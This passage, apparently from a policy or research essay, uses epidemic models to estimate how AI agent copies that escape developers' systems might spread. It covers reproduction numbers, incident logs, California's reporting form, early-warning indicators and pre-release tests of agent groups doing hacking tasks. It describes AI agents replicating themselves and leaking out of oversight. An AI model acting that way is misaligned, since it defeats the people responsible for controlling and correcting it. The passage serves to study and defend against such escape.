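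Growth also distorts the estimate of R. In the earlier example of a leaking fleet, 1,590 of the 8,700 copies in generation 30 were introductions. The formula gives an R of 0.82, although the true value was 0.9, because each generation of successors came from a smaller generation of parents. If investigators know when each cluster started, they can avoid this error by following all the clusters introduced in one month until they end, but they have to wait for the answer.

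Counts of how many successors each case has are especially valuable because they show directly how uneven transmission is. Zhao and colleagues used contact-tracing data on 2,048 COVID-19 cases in mainland China, of which 1,241 led to no known further case. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith had to infer the unevenness from cluster sizes and were left with a very wide interval for the dispersion parameter k.

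Much of this information is probably already in developers' logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the companies running agents include activity logs, system documentation, change logs and details of the agent's tools in incident reports, or keep them for investigators. Change logs would help identify the agent's version, and activity logs could show an agent starting another one. These logs would be less useful once a copy had left the systems that keep them.

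California's reporting law doesn't specifically require a family tree of copies. According to the text on CounselStack, the state's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. A developer could mention parents and successors in the description, but those items don't require it. Because harmless escapes may not qualify, the reports would also tend to leave out the small clusters that the simple formula depends on. Adding a few fields to the form would be easy, but it wouldn't capture those missing clusters.

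### Would the warning come in time?

If R rises slowly, signs may appear before it reaches one. Suppose 100 extra copies appear in a population fed by steady introductions. After five generations, the excess would shrink to about three copies at R = 0.5, but only to about 77 at R = 0.95. Because disturbances fade more slowly near the threshold, the number of copies swings more widely and each count resembles the previous one more closely. Epidemiologists call this critical slowing down and have tried to use it as an early warning.

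Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, tested ten such indicators on European data from 2020. Most tended to fall before the second wave instead of rising. In nearly all the countries, R had started to climb again before cases from the first wave had settled at a low level. The indicators worked in a simulation where R stayed at 0.5 for 200 days before rising gradually, but became unreliable when it stayed there for only 50 days. Dablander and colleagues conclude that the theory behind the indicators applies only if conditions change slowly compared with the spread of the disease.

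A model release can push R past the threshold in a day. Suppose R has been 0.5 for years and a new open-weight model has an R of 1.1. Clusters of the older models couldn't have given any warning, because nothing about them was changing. The first evidence would have to come from clusters of the new model.

That evidence could arrive quickly. If the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution, about 27% of the new model's introductions would reach 20 copies, a size that is already anomalous at R = 0.5. On average, the first cluster of that size would come with the fourth introduction. But about two-thirds of such clusters would never die out by chance, so the warning would usually be the start of the large cascade itself.

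Defenders might still have time to act. At R = 1.1, a cluster that keeps growing takes about 25 generations on average to get from 20 copies to 1,000. At R = 2, it takes five or six. If a generation lasts a day, defenders would have more than three weeks at R = 1.1 and less than a week at R = 2. According to the National Law Review, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, which would be too slow at R = 2 even if somebody noticed the cluster immediately.

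Estimating R for a new model before releasing it would be safer. Crawley and Tanaka propose running gradually larger groups of agents in a controlled environment and measuring how their success at hacking tasks changes with group size. They want developers to repeat this for each model generation, because a more capable model may need fewer agents to sustain a population. The tests could also reveal a critical population size, which even a perfect record of small clusters would not show.
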